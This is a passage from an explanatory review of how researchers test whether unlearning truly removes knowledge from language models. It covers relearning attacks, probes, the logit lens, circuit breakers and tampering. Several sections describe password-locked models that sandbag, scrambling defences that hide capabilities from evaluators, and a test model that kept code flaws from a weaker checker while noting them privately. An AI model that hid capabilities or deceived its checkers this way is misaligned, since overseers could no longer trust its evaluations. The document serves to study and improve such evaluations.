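Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Dividing accounts for any benefit that both models get from practising multiple-choice questions. For the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text), the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

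Heavier unlearning didn't solve the problem. On Years, stronger RMU lowered accuracy on the retained material to 25%, no better than guessing. After retraining on T, the model still scored high on V.

The recovery rate is flawed, though, because it divides raw accuracies without correcting for guessing. Even a model that has lost all of the knowledge gets a rate well above zero. The table shows what an 88% recovery rate would mean at three invented levels of original accuracy.

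| Original accuracy | Accuracy at an 88% recovery rate | Knowledge recovered, corrected for guessing | Recovery rate of a model that only guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 76% | 50% |
| 70% | 61.6% | 81% | 36% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 83% | 28% |

The third column subtracts 25 points from both accuracies before dividing. With an original accuracy of 70%, that gives 36.6/45, or about 81%. So "88%" overstates how much knowledge returned, and a rate of 36% or even 50% could mean that none did. The main conclusion still holds after this correction, because at least three-quarters of the knowledge would have come back.

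It also matters whether T reveals anything about the answers in V. To check this for Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on those in T. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, about 6 points above guessing. This was the best of several attempts on a small set of questions, so luck could account for much of the difference. Retraining on T taught the model very little about V, which Feng and colleagues' experiment did not show for TOFU.

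The check covers only the birthdays. Llama already knew the facts in the other three datasets, and a similar check on them would need a comparable model that had never learned the material. For those datasets, the argument depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose and filtered the facts. The MMLU result is the most reassuring of the three, because retraining on four unrelated groups of subjects seems unlikely to teach most of the answers in a fifth.

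They also tried the attack on a model that was certain to contain the knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it knew 98% of them. Then they froze those layers, so that unlearning couldn't change them, and applied gradient difference to the second half. They had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, to make the hiding as selective as possible. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. The failed attacks on RMU weren't calibrated like this, on a model known to contain the knowledge. However, this test hid the knowledge with gradient difference, not by scrambling activations.

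### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Random Birthdays gave a different result from the other datasets. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that scored 31.2% would have a recovery rate of about 32%, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. The rate stayed high for RMU, the scrambling defence, which only hid facts that the other methods could apparently erase.

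An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back after all the methods. A reviewer asked about repeated names, and Deeb and Roger discovered that some people in the dataset had two different birthdays. The result changed after they fixed the mistake.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts, which a model must first be taught, will make unlearning look better than it is. This is mainly a problem when the test fails to recover a fact. If a model recovers a fact about an imaginary author, the fact must have survived unlearning. But a developer can't assume from a failed recovery that the same method would remove knowledge of viruses picked up from thousands of documents.

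Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of this kind, but more recent work is consistent with their result. Chew and colleagues compared real and invented faces and landmarks in two models that accept images. The models knew the real ones from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

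They add a mathematical argument about the price of forgetting. A developer can always undo fine-tuning at no cost to other knowledge, by going back to the weights from before it. For knowledge from pretraining there is no such earlier copy. Under the paper's assumptions, other knowledge must then suffer a loss of at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where γ is how far the score on the target knowledge has to fall, and μ, K and ε₀ are constants. The first term grows with the square of γ, so thorough forgetting costs disproportionately more than partial forgetting. This is a result about the difficulty of lowering a score, and it leaves open whether the knowledge has left the weights once the score is low.

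The invented subjects in these comparisons differ from the real ones in several ways at once. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied only the wording of the training text. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then used gradient ascent and a second method to remove some of those facts. Facts seen in three different wordings were harder to remove than facts seen in one. Mixing facts within a passage had an even larger effect. When the facts to forget shared passages with facts to keep, unlearning nearly always damaged both at about the same rate. Putting each fact in a separate sentence made selective removal easier.

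Web pages and research papers state the same fact in many wordings and alongside other facts, so these results could plausibly explain why pretrained knowledge is hard to remove. But Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. They also found that rewording everything, including the facts to keep, made unlearning more effective overall, so variety in the training text doesn't always make unlearning harder.

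### Methods that resist retraining on T

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) think Deeb and Roger saw so much recovery because they let unlearning do too much general damage. Making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakens its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly by their measure. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore comes from damage to general knowledge, such as the idea of a capital city. Retraining on other facts repairs that general knowledge, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

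In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang recorded each model's accuracy on the facts being unlearned when its error on retained text had grown by 0.1%. Retraining on separate facts raised accuracy no higher than that level, so the forgetting before that point lasted, while later forgetting was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had allowed performance on retained material to drop by up to 5%. Sondej and Yang's own method, CIR, leaves out patterns that many texts share when it computes each change to the weights, so that the change targets what is specific to a fact.

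*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combined CIR with its own method, MCU, and retrained the result on T. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% on computer security questions from WMDP. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%, or about 91% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing. The best combination resisted retraining fairly well, rising from 25.9% to only 31.6%, or about 20% of the original knowledge, with MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Dividing 31.6 by 57.6 without correcting for guessing would have given 55%, overstating how much knowledge remained.

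These figures suggest that developers can do much better than RMU, but they don't establish that the missing 80% is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because learning to answer T would then not uncover V. The usual explanation for MCU's success, that its changes are too irregular for an attacker to rebuild, raises the same concern, because such changes would stop the attack whether the facts in V had been erased or were each hidden in a different way.

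The design also works only if the knowledge comes in separate pieces. Practising half of a set of programming problems makes anyone better at the other half, so Deeb and Roger see no good way to split a skill like coding into T and V. For the same reason, they removed the questions in WMDP that tested skills, so their 88% describes only the recall of single facts.

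## What can a probe show about what a model knows?

Any test that retrains a model may teach it the answers. A tester can avoid this by reading the model's activations while it processes a question, without retraining it. The activations in a middle layer may contain the answer even if the model never outputs it. Researchers commonly look for it with a linear probe or the logit lens.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

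A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For a four-choice exam such as WMDP, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on every question and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token. In Zephyr-7B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Split the questions into a training half and a test half.
3. Give the probe a list of 4,096 weights for each of the letters A, B, C and D. To score a letter, multiply each number in the activation by the matching weight and add up the results. The probe's answer is the letter with the highest score.
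4. Adjust the probe's weights until it picks the right letters on the training half. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Count how often the probe picks the right letter on the test half, then start again at the next layer.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers and each question has two options. In the training half, the activations are (3, 1) and (2, 0) when the answer is A, and (−1, 2) and (0, 3) when it is B. Training could produce a probe whose score is the first number minus the second. The four scores are then 2, 2, −3 and −3, so picking A whenever the score is positive, and B otherwise, gets all four questions right. A test question with an activation of (4, 1) scores 3, so the probe picks A.

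A probe's accuracy is evidence of what the model knows only when it is measured on the test half of the questions. A four-way probe on Zephyr-7B has 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 weights, while half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions is about 637. With that many weights, a probe can usually fit the training half perfectly, even if the "right" letters were chosen at random. On the test half, a probe that has no information about the answers should score about 25%, though luck could easily put it anywhere from 22% to 28%. If someone probes 32 such layers and reports only the best score, that score will tend to be near the top of that range.

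### Reading a provisional answer with the logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the model's last step, which turns the top layer's activation into token scores, and applies it to a middle layer's activation, skipping the layers in between. The highest-scoring letter among A, B, C and D is the model's provisional answer at that layer.

Łucki and colleagues used the lens on the original Zephyr-7B and could read correct answers to WMDP's biology questions at layer 19 of 32. At the best layer, the provisional answers were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model's final answers.

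Nobody trains the lens, so it can't learn the exam's patterns as a probe can. But it will miss an answer that a middle layer represents in a form the last step can't decode. A trained probe might find that answer.

### The probe test in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues recognised that a model could keep hazardous knowledge and simply refuse to share it, so they tested for this with probes. They applied CUT, the first version of RMU, to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, then trained four-way linear probes at every layer. They used half the questions on biology and computer security to train the probes and the other half to test them. For both subjects and both models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. On this basis, they wrote that CUT "does not merely mask or hide" the information.

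Further tests have supported the measurement. Jang and colleagues probed the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and also found no meaningful information. Łucki and colleagues used the lens on the same release, and the best layer reached only 31.8% accuracy, or about 17% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing. But removing the noise directions, which changes no weights, had restored the same model's accuracy to 64.7%, so the model still had the knowledge that the lens and the probes failed to find.

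The lens alone made RMU look like the most thorough of the three methods that Łucki and colleagues compared. The best layer scored 38.6% after NPO and 48.2% after DPO, both higher than after RMU. A developer who used the lens to choose among the three would have picked RMU, the method after which knowledge was easiest to bring back.

### Why a blank reading doesn't show removal

A probe reads a model's activations, which a scrambling defence corrupts. After RMU, the upper layers keep their weights but receive nearly the same input for every dangerous question, so they don't compute the answer and a probe can't read it from their activations.

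In the toy example, scrambling might move all four training activations close to (6, 8). The old probe would then give every question the same answer. Someone could train a new probe on the scrambled activations. In a real model, where each activation has thousands of numbers, the new probe could fit the training half by using the small differences that remain. But those differences at best distinguish one question from another. The upper layers compute the answer to a new question, and a linear probe can't perform that computation.

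A tester finds little in the later layers because RMU scrambles their activations, and probing the earlier layers doesn't help much either. RMU doesn't train Zephyr-7B's first four layers, so their activations are identical to the original model's. Those activations still encode the question, but the model has probably not yet computed the answer.

Jang and colleagues compared three readings of a model's answer across eight unlearning methods: the letter the model wrote, the letter it gave the highest probability, and, for the RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr-7B, the letter a probe picked. The Hindi filler text that improved the ELM model's written answers also improved the other two readings. The filler contained no biology and the weights had not changed, so the knowledge must have been in the weights even when ordinary prompts failed to bring it out.

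For RMU, however, the same researchers took the probes' failure to find knowledge as evidence that it had been removed. Their detailed results suggest another explanation. The RMU model beat chance when it wrote a valid answer letter, but when it wrote something else, the letter it gave the highest probability was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. This pattern would appear if noise wiped out the answer whenever it set in, whether or not the weights still held the facts.

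A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, as is the failure of the standard attack. To learn more, a tester would have to remove the noise before probing or examine the weights directly.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, propose projecting parts of the weights onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens projects activations, to see which concepts those parts encode. No text passes through the model, so a dangerous word can't set off any noise, and a defence can't pass this check by scrambling activations. RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers untouched, so this method will find the same concepts in those layers before and after RMU. That doesn't prove the model can still use the knowledge, because a fact in layer 20 may depend on something that RMU damaged in layer 6.

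### When the probe learns the task

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with knowledge that the probe gained in its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. Probes trained to read a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations were right about 97% of the time. This could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech. But if the activations preserve which word the model is reading, a large enough probe could also have memorised each word's part of speech.

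To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang made up a second task that only memorising could solve. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the same number of labels as in the real task. A word keeps its random label wherever it appears, so the labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They call this a control task, and define

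selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe did very slightly better on parts of speech, but it could also learn almost any labelling, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the extra layer to ten units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% but part-of-speech accuracy only to 97.2%.

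Selectivity can also change which layer of a model seems to hold the information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may only mean that a probe can more easily identify the current word from that layer.

Control tasks are still standard advice, and a recent survey of methods for studying the inside of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), teaches the same formula. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, shuffled the labels between sequences and trained control probes of the same size on them. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% while the real probes scored almost 100%, which rules out memorising as the explanation.

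A control with random labels is less useful for an exam like WMDP. Hewitt and Liang's probes could do well on the control task because the same words came up in training and in testing. Each WMDP question comes up only once, so a probe that memorises random answers to the training half will still score about 25% on the test half. The greater danger is that the questions contain cues, such as a right option that tends to be the longest. A probe could exploit these cues and still pass the control, because random answers don't follow them. A better check is to train the same probe on a model that can't know the answers and see how well the probe does.

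The table sets out how far each result goes.

| Score on the test half | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | The activations contain something that predicts the right answers | Whether the model knows the answers or the probe learned to spot them, and whether the model could ever write them out |
| Close to chance | This kind of probe can't find the answers at this layer with these prompts | Whether the weights still hold the facts, and whether another prompt, an edit or a different probe would reveal them |

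### Probes that found more than the output showed

Probes have had more success with unlearning methods that leave activations mostly intact. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) examines a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels by fine-tuning it on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the books. When asked to continue passages about Harry Potter, it scored 77% lower than the original model on a measure of familiarity with the stories.

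Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right answer, an easy wrong answer and a hard one. They trained a linear probe at each layer of the original and unlearned models to pick the right answer from a pair. Probes on the two models were equally accurate when the wrong answer was easy. Probes on the unlearned model did somewhat worse when the wrong answer was hard, but still better than the original model did when it answered the questions itself.

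That last comparison has two possible explanations. The original model may have knowledge that its answers don't show, but the probes may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's style of wrong answer. The researchers therefore also tried an unsupervised probe, which looks for a direction in the activations that classifies opposite answers to a question consistently. It uses the correct answers only to decide which end of the direction means "right", so it can learn little about the test from them. On the easy pairs, these probes also did about equally well on both models and beat the original model's own answers, although some layers of the unlearned model gave poor results. On the hard pairs, they did no better than the models' own answers, and the results varied from layer to layer. The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore good for easy questions and weaker for hard ones.

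In this case a tester could have found much of the knowledge without a probe, by asking short-answer trivia questions. The unlearned model did better on these than the original. The unlearning had mainly stopped it from writing like someone who had read the books.

Classifiers, which assign labels rather than write text, show a similar pattern. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes could recover close to the original accuracy on the forgotten material after unlearning. They trace this to a mismatch between the last layer's activations, which still separate the categories well, and the final step that turns those activations into labels. They also show that changing only this final step can make a classifier fail on a forgotten category, with little effect on the rest. Their proof assumes that the activations for each category cluster tightly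 around an average, and they support it with experiments that train only the final step.

The damage here comes after the activations that a probe reads, so it doesn't affect the probe's result. A scrambling defence damages the model before most of the layers a tester would probe. Probes that work on the first kind of model may therefore miss hidden knowledge in the second. A high probe score on a classifier also doesn't prove that it retained knowledge from training, because a network can sometimes separate categories it has never trained on.

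### A stronger probe that finds knowledge in RMU models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same gap can exist in a language model. If moving an activation in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, information stored along that direction does not affect the output.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores a + 2b, 3a + 2b and 2b. The activation (1, 5) gives scores of 11, 13 and 10, while (1, −5) gives −9, −7 and −10. The differences between the scores are the same, so the model writes the same thing in both cases. If b is 5 when the answer to a question is yes and −5 when it is no, a probe can read the answer perfectly while the output reveals nothing about it. More generally, when the direction changes the scores by almost the same amount, the paper shows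 that

information in the output ≤ ε² × variance of the signal

where ε measures how far the changes are from equal. The information in the activation has a separate lower limit that doesn't depend on ε at all, so a developer can push the output's share to zero without erasing anything.

The researchers then looked for such information with a probe that writes whole answers. At each layer, they copied the model's final step, so the probe began as a logit lens, and trained the copy on 80% of the questions and answers from the forget set. They tested it on the other 20%. One question was about the year of a stag party described in a news article. Three models, each treated with a different unlearning method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 of all three gave the correct year, 2005.

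Their result for RMU contradicts the earlier probe tests. On hazardous biology, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods they compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But when another language model graded the probes' written answers, RMU leaked substantially more than the other methods. The researchers argue that a multiple-choice probe can fail just because the ranking of the four answer letters is disturbed, while much of the information needed to write an answer may survive.

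That's plausible, and it agrees with what happened when others removed the noise. But this probe can also learn the task from its own training data much more easily than a four-way linear probe can. With Zephyr-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 131 million weights, some 8,000 times as many as the linear probe. It trains on roughly 1,000 answers about hazardous biology, and some of what it writes could come from them. The researchers report neither a control task nor the score of a model that never learned the material, so it's hard to say how much of the leaked information was already in the RMU model.

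PARS, a defence proposed in the same paper, trains a model so that probes at several layers find as little as possible. If a probe then finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the developer has trained the model to produce that result. On a set of news articles, the model's score for reciting the text fell from 56.3 to 0.9 out of 100, then rose to 26.8 after 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set. This was the best result among the methods tested. Some of the rise could be new learning, but it suggests that the training had not removed everything.

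### Detecting the defence

Probes are more reliable for detecting that a defence has taken effect than for showing what a model knows, because the defence disturbs the activations that the probe reads. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the circuit-breaker defence, suggests that a probe could trigger the switch from gibberish to an ordinary refusal.

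They also tried replacing circuit breakers with a probe, a classifier trained to tell activations during harmful answers from activations during ordinary ones. They ran it on every token of a reply, and if it flagged any token, the system replaced the reply with a refusal. They set the threshold so that the system refused harmless requests about as often as a model with circuit breakers failed to answer them. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across plain requests and four kinds of attack.

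| Protection | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| With a linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| With a probe that has two hidden layers | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| With circuit breakers instead | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The attackers didn't know about the probe, so it might do worse against people who tried to fool it. Still, it provided most of the protection that circuit breakers did without changing the model's weights, so the model kept every dangerous fact it started with. A large drop in successful attacks can therefore come entirely from recognising and blocking harmful answers.

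A tester can also look for signs that a developer has applied unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves "fingerprints" in a model's behaviour and activations. When the prompts concerned the forgotten topic, they could tell with more than 90% accuracy from a model's responses whether it had undergone unlearning, at every model size they tried. For large models, detection remained reliable even when the prompts were unrelated to the topic.

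Other traces can reveal which texts a developer wanted the model to forget. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested 258 models treated with four unlearning methods and could identify examples from this forget set with up to 99% accuracy. They note that someone can work out what a developer targeted even if no query retrieves the knowledge. This could expose private data or a company's internal policies.

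A trace counts against the claim that a model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the material. It doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge, because erasing a fact completely could leave a trace just as easily as hiding it. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who recognises an unlearned model could try to reverse-engineer what it forgot. That person could learn from the trace which topics to try, but not whether there is anything left to recover.

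## Could an evaluator mistake a locked capability for a missing one?

When every attempt to get an answer out of a model fails, an evaluator usually can't check whether the model lacks the knowledge, because nobody has a separate record of what its weights contain. Some researchers therefore build test models in which they hide a capability themselves, then see which methods of elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) find it.

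### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The resulting password-locked models solve problems well with the password and badly without it. If an evaluator who doesn't know the password reports that a model can't do something, the researchers can check by adding the password to the prompt.

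They locked models of about 7 billion weights on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering MMLU questions. They then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them on correct answers, without using the password. On the three tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which teaches a model much less than a long written answer does.

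Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model but didn't reach their own full hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without demonstrating any, often worked too, but not when the locked model almost never produced an answer worth rewarding.

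*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of whether evaluators could tell locked models from ordinary ones. In the main exercise, one team built five models and locked two of them. The other team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the locked ones without training any of the models. It found one, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three ordinary models as locked. Once the evaluators could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

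A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every locked model in the exercise. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that anyone had hidden a capability. Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally create a locked model by trying and failing to remove a dangerous capability with a shallow unlearning method.

Training opened all of these locks fairly easily. Greenblatt and colleagues say they made no special effort to protect theirs against clever prompts and didn't try to model a developer who deliberately makes fine-tuning fail.

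### Adding a scrambling defence to the lock

Le, Tan and Williams-King tested a much harder lock in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026). They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer school science questions correctly with a password and wrongly without it. They then added representation rerouting, the training behind circuit breakers, to scramble the model's activations as well when the password was missing.

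They measured each attempt to unlock the model by the share of the gap it closed:

recovery = (accuracy after the attempt − accuracy without the password) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy without it)

If a model scores 85% with the password and 5% without it, an attempt that raises its accuracy to 45% recovers 50% of the difference.

Their own method sets a few of the locked model's activations to the values they typically take when the password is present. On eleven models with ordinary locks, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, it recovered between 94% and 101% of the accuracy gap, about as much as fine-tuning. On the model with rerouting, the same edit slightly lowered accuracy, a recovery of −11%. Nothing else they tried on that model, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%.

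Yet the model still had the capability, which the researchers describe as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the original model's. Removing the add-on weights that held the rerouting brought back the ordinary lock, which the researchers already knew how to open. An evaluator without the password could have tried all of these methods and wrongly concluded that the model had never learned school science.

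Even the 19% may be an overestimate, because a model trained to answer wrongly can score far below the 25% expected from guessing. In the example above, a model that switched from wrong answers to random ones would have a recovery of 25% without using any knowledge.

The result comes from only four training runs of one small model on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also built the lock deliberately, with a clear signal that opens it, and an unlearned model may have nothing like that. They tried each method only to a limited extent, so more fine-tuning might have worked.

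In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (October 2026) trained a test model with 35 billion weights to look for flaws in computer code but keep quiet about those that a weaker checker would miss. The model kept naming the flaws in its private reasoning, which confirmed that it hadn't lost the skill. Without this check, they argue, a failed attempt at elicitation is little evidence about the method, since the model might have no hidden skill to find.

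No prompt got the model to report any of the hidden flaws. The researchers then fine-tuned it on unrelated conversations. After 384 training steps, six times their standard amount, it still reported at most 14% of the flaws, so a tester who stopped there would have judged the lock robust. After 512 steps it reported 40%, about as many as the original model did after the standard amount of the same training. With still more training, it began to write incoherently, and a tester who went straight to 1,024 steps would have found a broken model.

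The training also damaged the skill it was supposed to reveal. The original model, which had no lock, found 71% of the hard flaws before the standard 64 steps of fine-tuning and only 32% afterwards. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, unless the tester has given an unlocked model the same training for comparison.

### Why RMU comes undone more easily

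RMU models differ sharply from the model that Le and colleagues built. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU's scrambling with brief fine-tuning or a simple edit. One likely reason for the difference is that RMU scrambles activations in only one small part of the model, pushing them towards a single vector that a tester can subtract.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, the same August group (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied rerouting on larger models. They built 15 rerouted locks, five on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, by training a wide band of middle layers. When the password is missing, each layer in the band disturbs the activations again, so a correction made at one layer is lost in the next. Editing a single layer recovered a median of 2% of the gap, compared with 96% for locks without rerouting.

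But another kind of edit recovered the full capability in all three models. Tan and colleagues saved some of the activations a model computes while reading the password, then supplied them at every layer while the model read a question. This is bound to work with the correct password, because it reproduces the calculation the model would have done with the password in the prompt. Surprisingly, activations from incorrect passwords in the same format worked just as well, and activations from part of the correct password recovered part of the capability.

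By the same reasoning, typing an incorrect password of that kind should also open these locks. Someone who guessed roughly what a password looked like could probably open a lock that no single-layer edit had opened, so the failed edits showed only that those particular edits don't work.

The rerouted locks also have two barriers, while RMU has only one. If fine-tuning undoes the rerouting, the model still tends to answer wrongly. An RMU model has no such tendency, so it can answer once the noise is gone.

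Results from Che and colleagues support this explanation. They used rerouting without a password lock to hide hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tampering restored most of the lost accuracy. Rerouting alone is therefore not enough to explain the 19% limit. But their model was about five times as large and their questions were different, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the lock. Testing the small Qwen model with rerouting but no lock would help to settle this.

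### Correct letters in incoherent text

Le and colleagues also tried their edit on a locked and rerouted model that other researchers had built and released. This time the edit seemed to work, but how well depended on how they scored the answers.

| What counted as a correct answer | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The model rated the right letter most probable | 89% |
| The model wrote the right letter | 94–99% |
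| The model gave a right answer in coherent text | 35% |

When the edited model wrote freely, its text scored 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password. The edit had restored the model's choice of answer but not its ability to write about it. Edited models with ordinary locks from the same source wrote as coherently as they did with the password, so the rerouting, not the edit, caused the damage.

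An evaluator who judged the edited model by its writing would therefore underestimate what it knows. The edit is the same for every question, so the correct letters must depend on knowledge in the weights. But an evaluator who looked only at the letters would overestimate how useful the edited model could be to someone who wanted an explanation or a plan. The 89% is more relevant to whether a developer has removed knowledge, while the 35% is closer to what a user could get from this particular edit.

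Results on the released model also show that the August result generalises poorly. Both this model and the one the researchers built themselves combined a password lock with rerouting, but after the same edit, recovery was 89% on the released model and −11% on the researchers' own, both scored by letter.

### The same kind of lock on two versions of Mistral

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two released models of this type. One started from the base version of Mistral, which was trained only to continue text, and the other from the instruct version, which was also trained to follow instructions. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, without the password. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

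| What the tester changed | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| The first words of the model's answer | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| The prompt, by adding five solved questions | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| All the weights, by fine-tuning | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| A few attention heads, by training small adjustments | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Starting the base version's answer for it was enough to unlock it, and so was a little fine-tuning. On the instruct version, the same two methods left accuracy close to guessing, and even the best method reached only 39.2%. An evaluator might therefore have called this kind of lock weak after testing only the base version, or thought there was little to find after testing only the instruct version.

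The fine-tuning figures are less impressive for the defence because Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only four examples. In their tests, four examples also failed to unlock Mistral models with ordinary locks, where full fine-tuning reached just 28% for the base version and 18% for the instruct version. Simple changes to the prompt or the start of the answer got at least 50% from the same models. These weak fine-tuning results fit Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice answers on MMLU took a few hundred examples to unlock.

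Results also varied within a single method, depending on which heads the researchers switched off. The rerouted instruct model scored 4.3% when they switched off the heads whose activations differed most between honest and locked answers. It scored 36.8% when they switched off the same number of heads but chose those that had lost the most connections to related heads. A tester who tried only the first selection rule would have seen no sign of the capability.

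### Tampering with the model

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should not rely on prompts alone, because nobody can try them all. A model may be capable of worse than the worst answer a tester finds. They compare evaluating a model to engineering, where designers test a structure under greater loads than they expect it to bear. For a language model, the extra load is tampering, meaning changes to its activations or weights that an ordinary user couldn't make.

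To see whether tampering gives a more cautious estimate, they attacked 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, 64 came from eight unlearning methods, with eight versions per method saved at different points in training, and the other was a public release. They used five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. Each attack had to work across many questions, which made it harder to succeed by forcing particular answers.

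On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Milder tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, recovered less knowledge but helped predict which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks.

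With six of the eight unlearning methods, fine-tuning the model for a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised its WMDP biology accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, far more than it is likely to have learned from that step. The attacks that searched for prompts needed thousands of runs of the model and usually recovered less knowledge.

A score measured without tampering can also be misleading. Che and colleagues scored each method on how much hazardous knowledge it suppressed and how much general ability it preserved, with 1 as the ideal. Representation rerouting scored highest, at 0.96, even though tampering brought back most of the knowledge it had suppressed. A developer who relied on that score would have chosen a method that kept the model from revealing the knowledge when prompted, but not after fine-tuning.

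All 65 models came from the same original model, and versions saved from one training run tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 65 separate models would. The increase in a model's WMDP score after tampering also didn't strongly predict how well the model did on a different test of biological capabilities, from the UK AI Security Institute.

Tampering usually reveals more of what a model can do than prompting does, but it still gives only a minimum. Le and colleagues describe it as a way to get upper-bound estimates, though their own rerouted lock is a counterexample. Adding the password to the prompt gave almost full accuracy, while none of their changes to the activations or weights, except removing the rerouting itself, recovered more than 19% of the gap.

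## What does a model that never learned the material look like?

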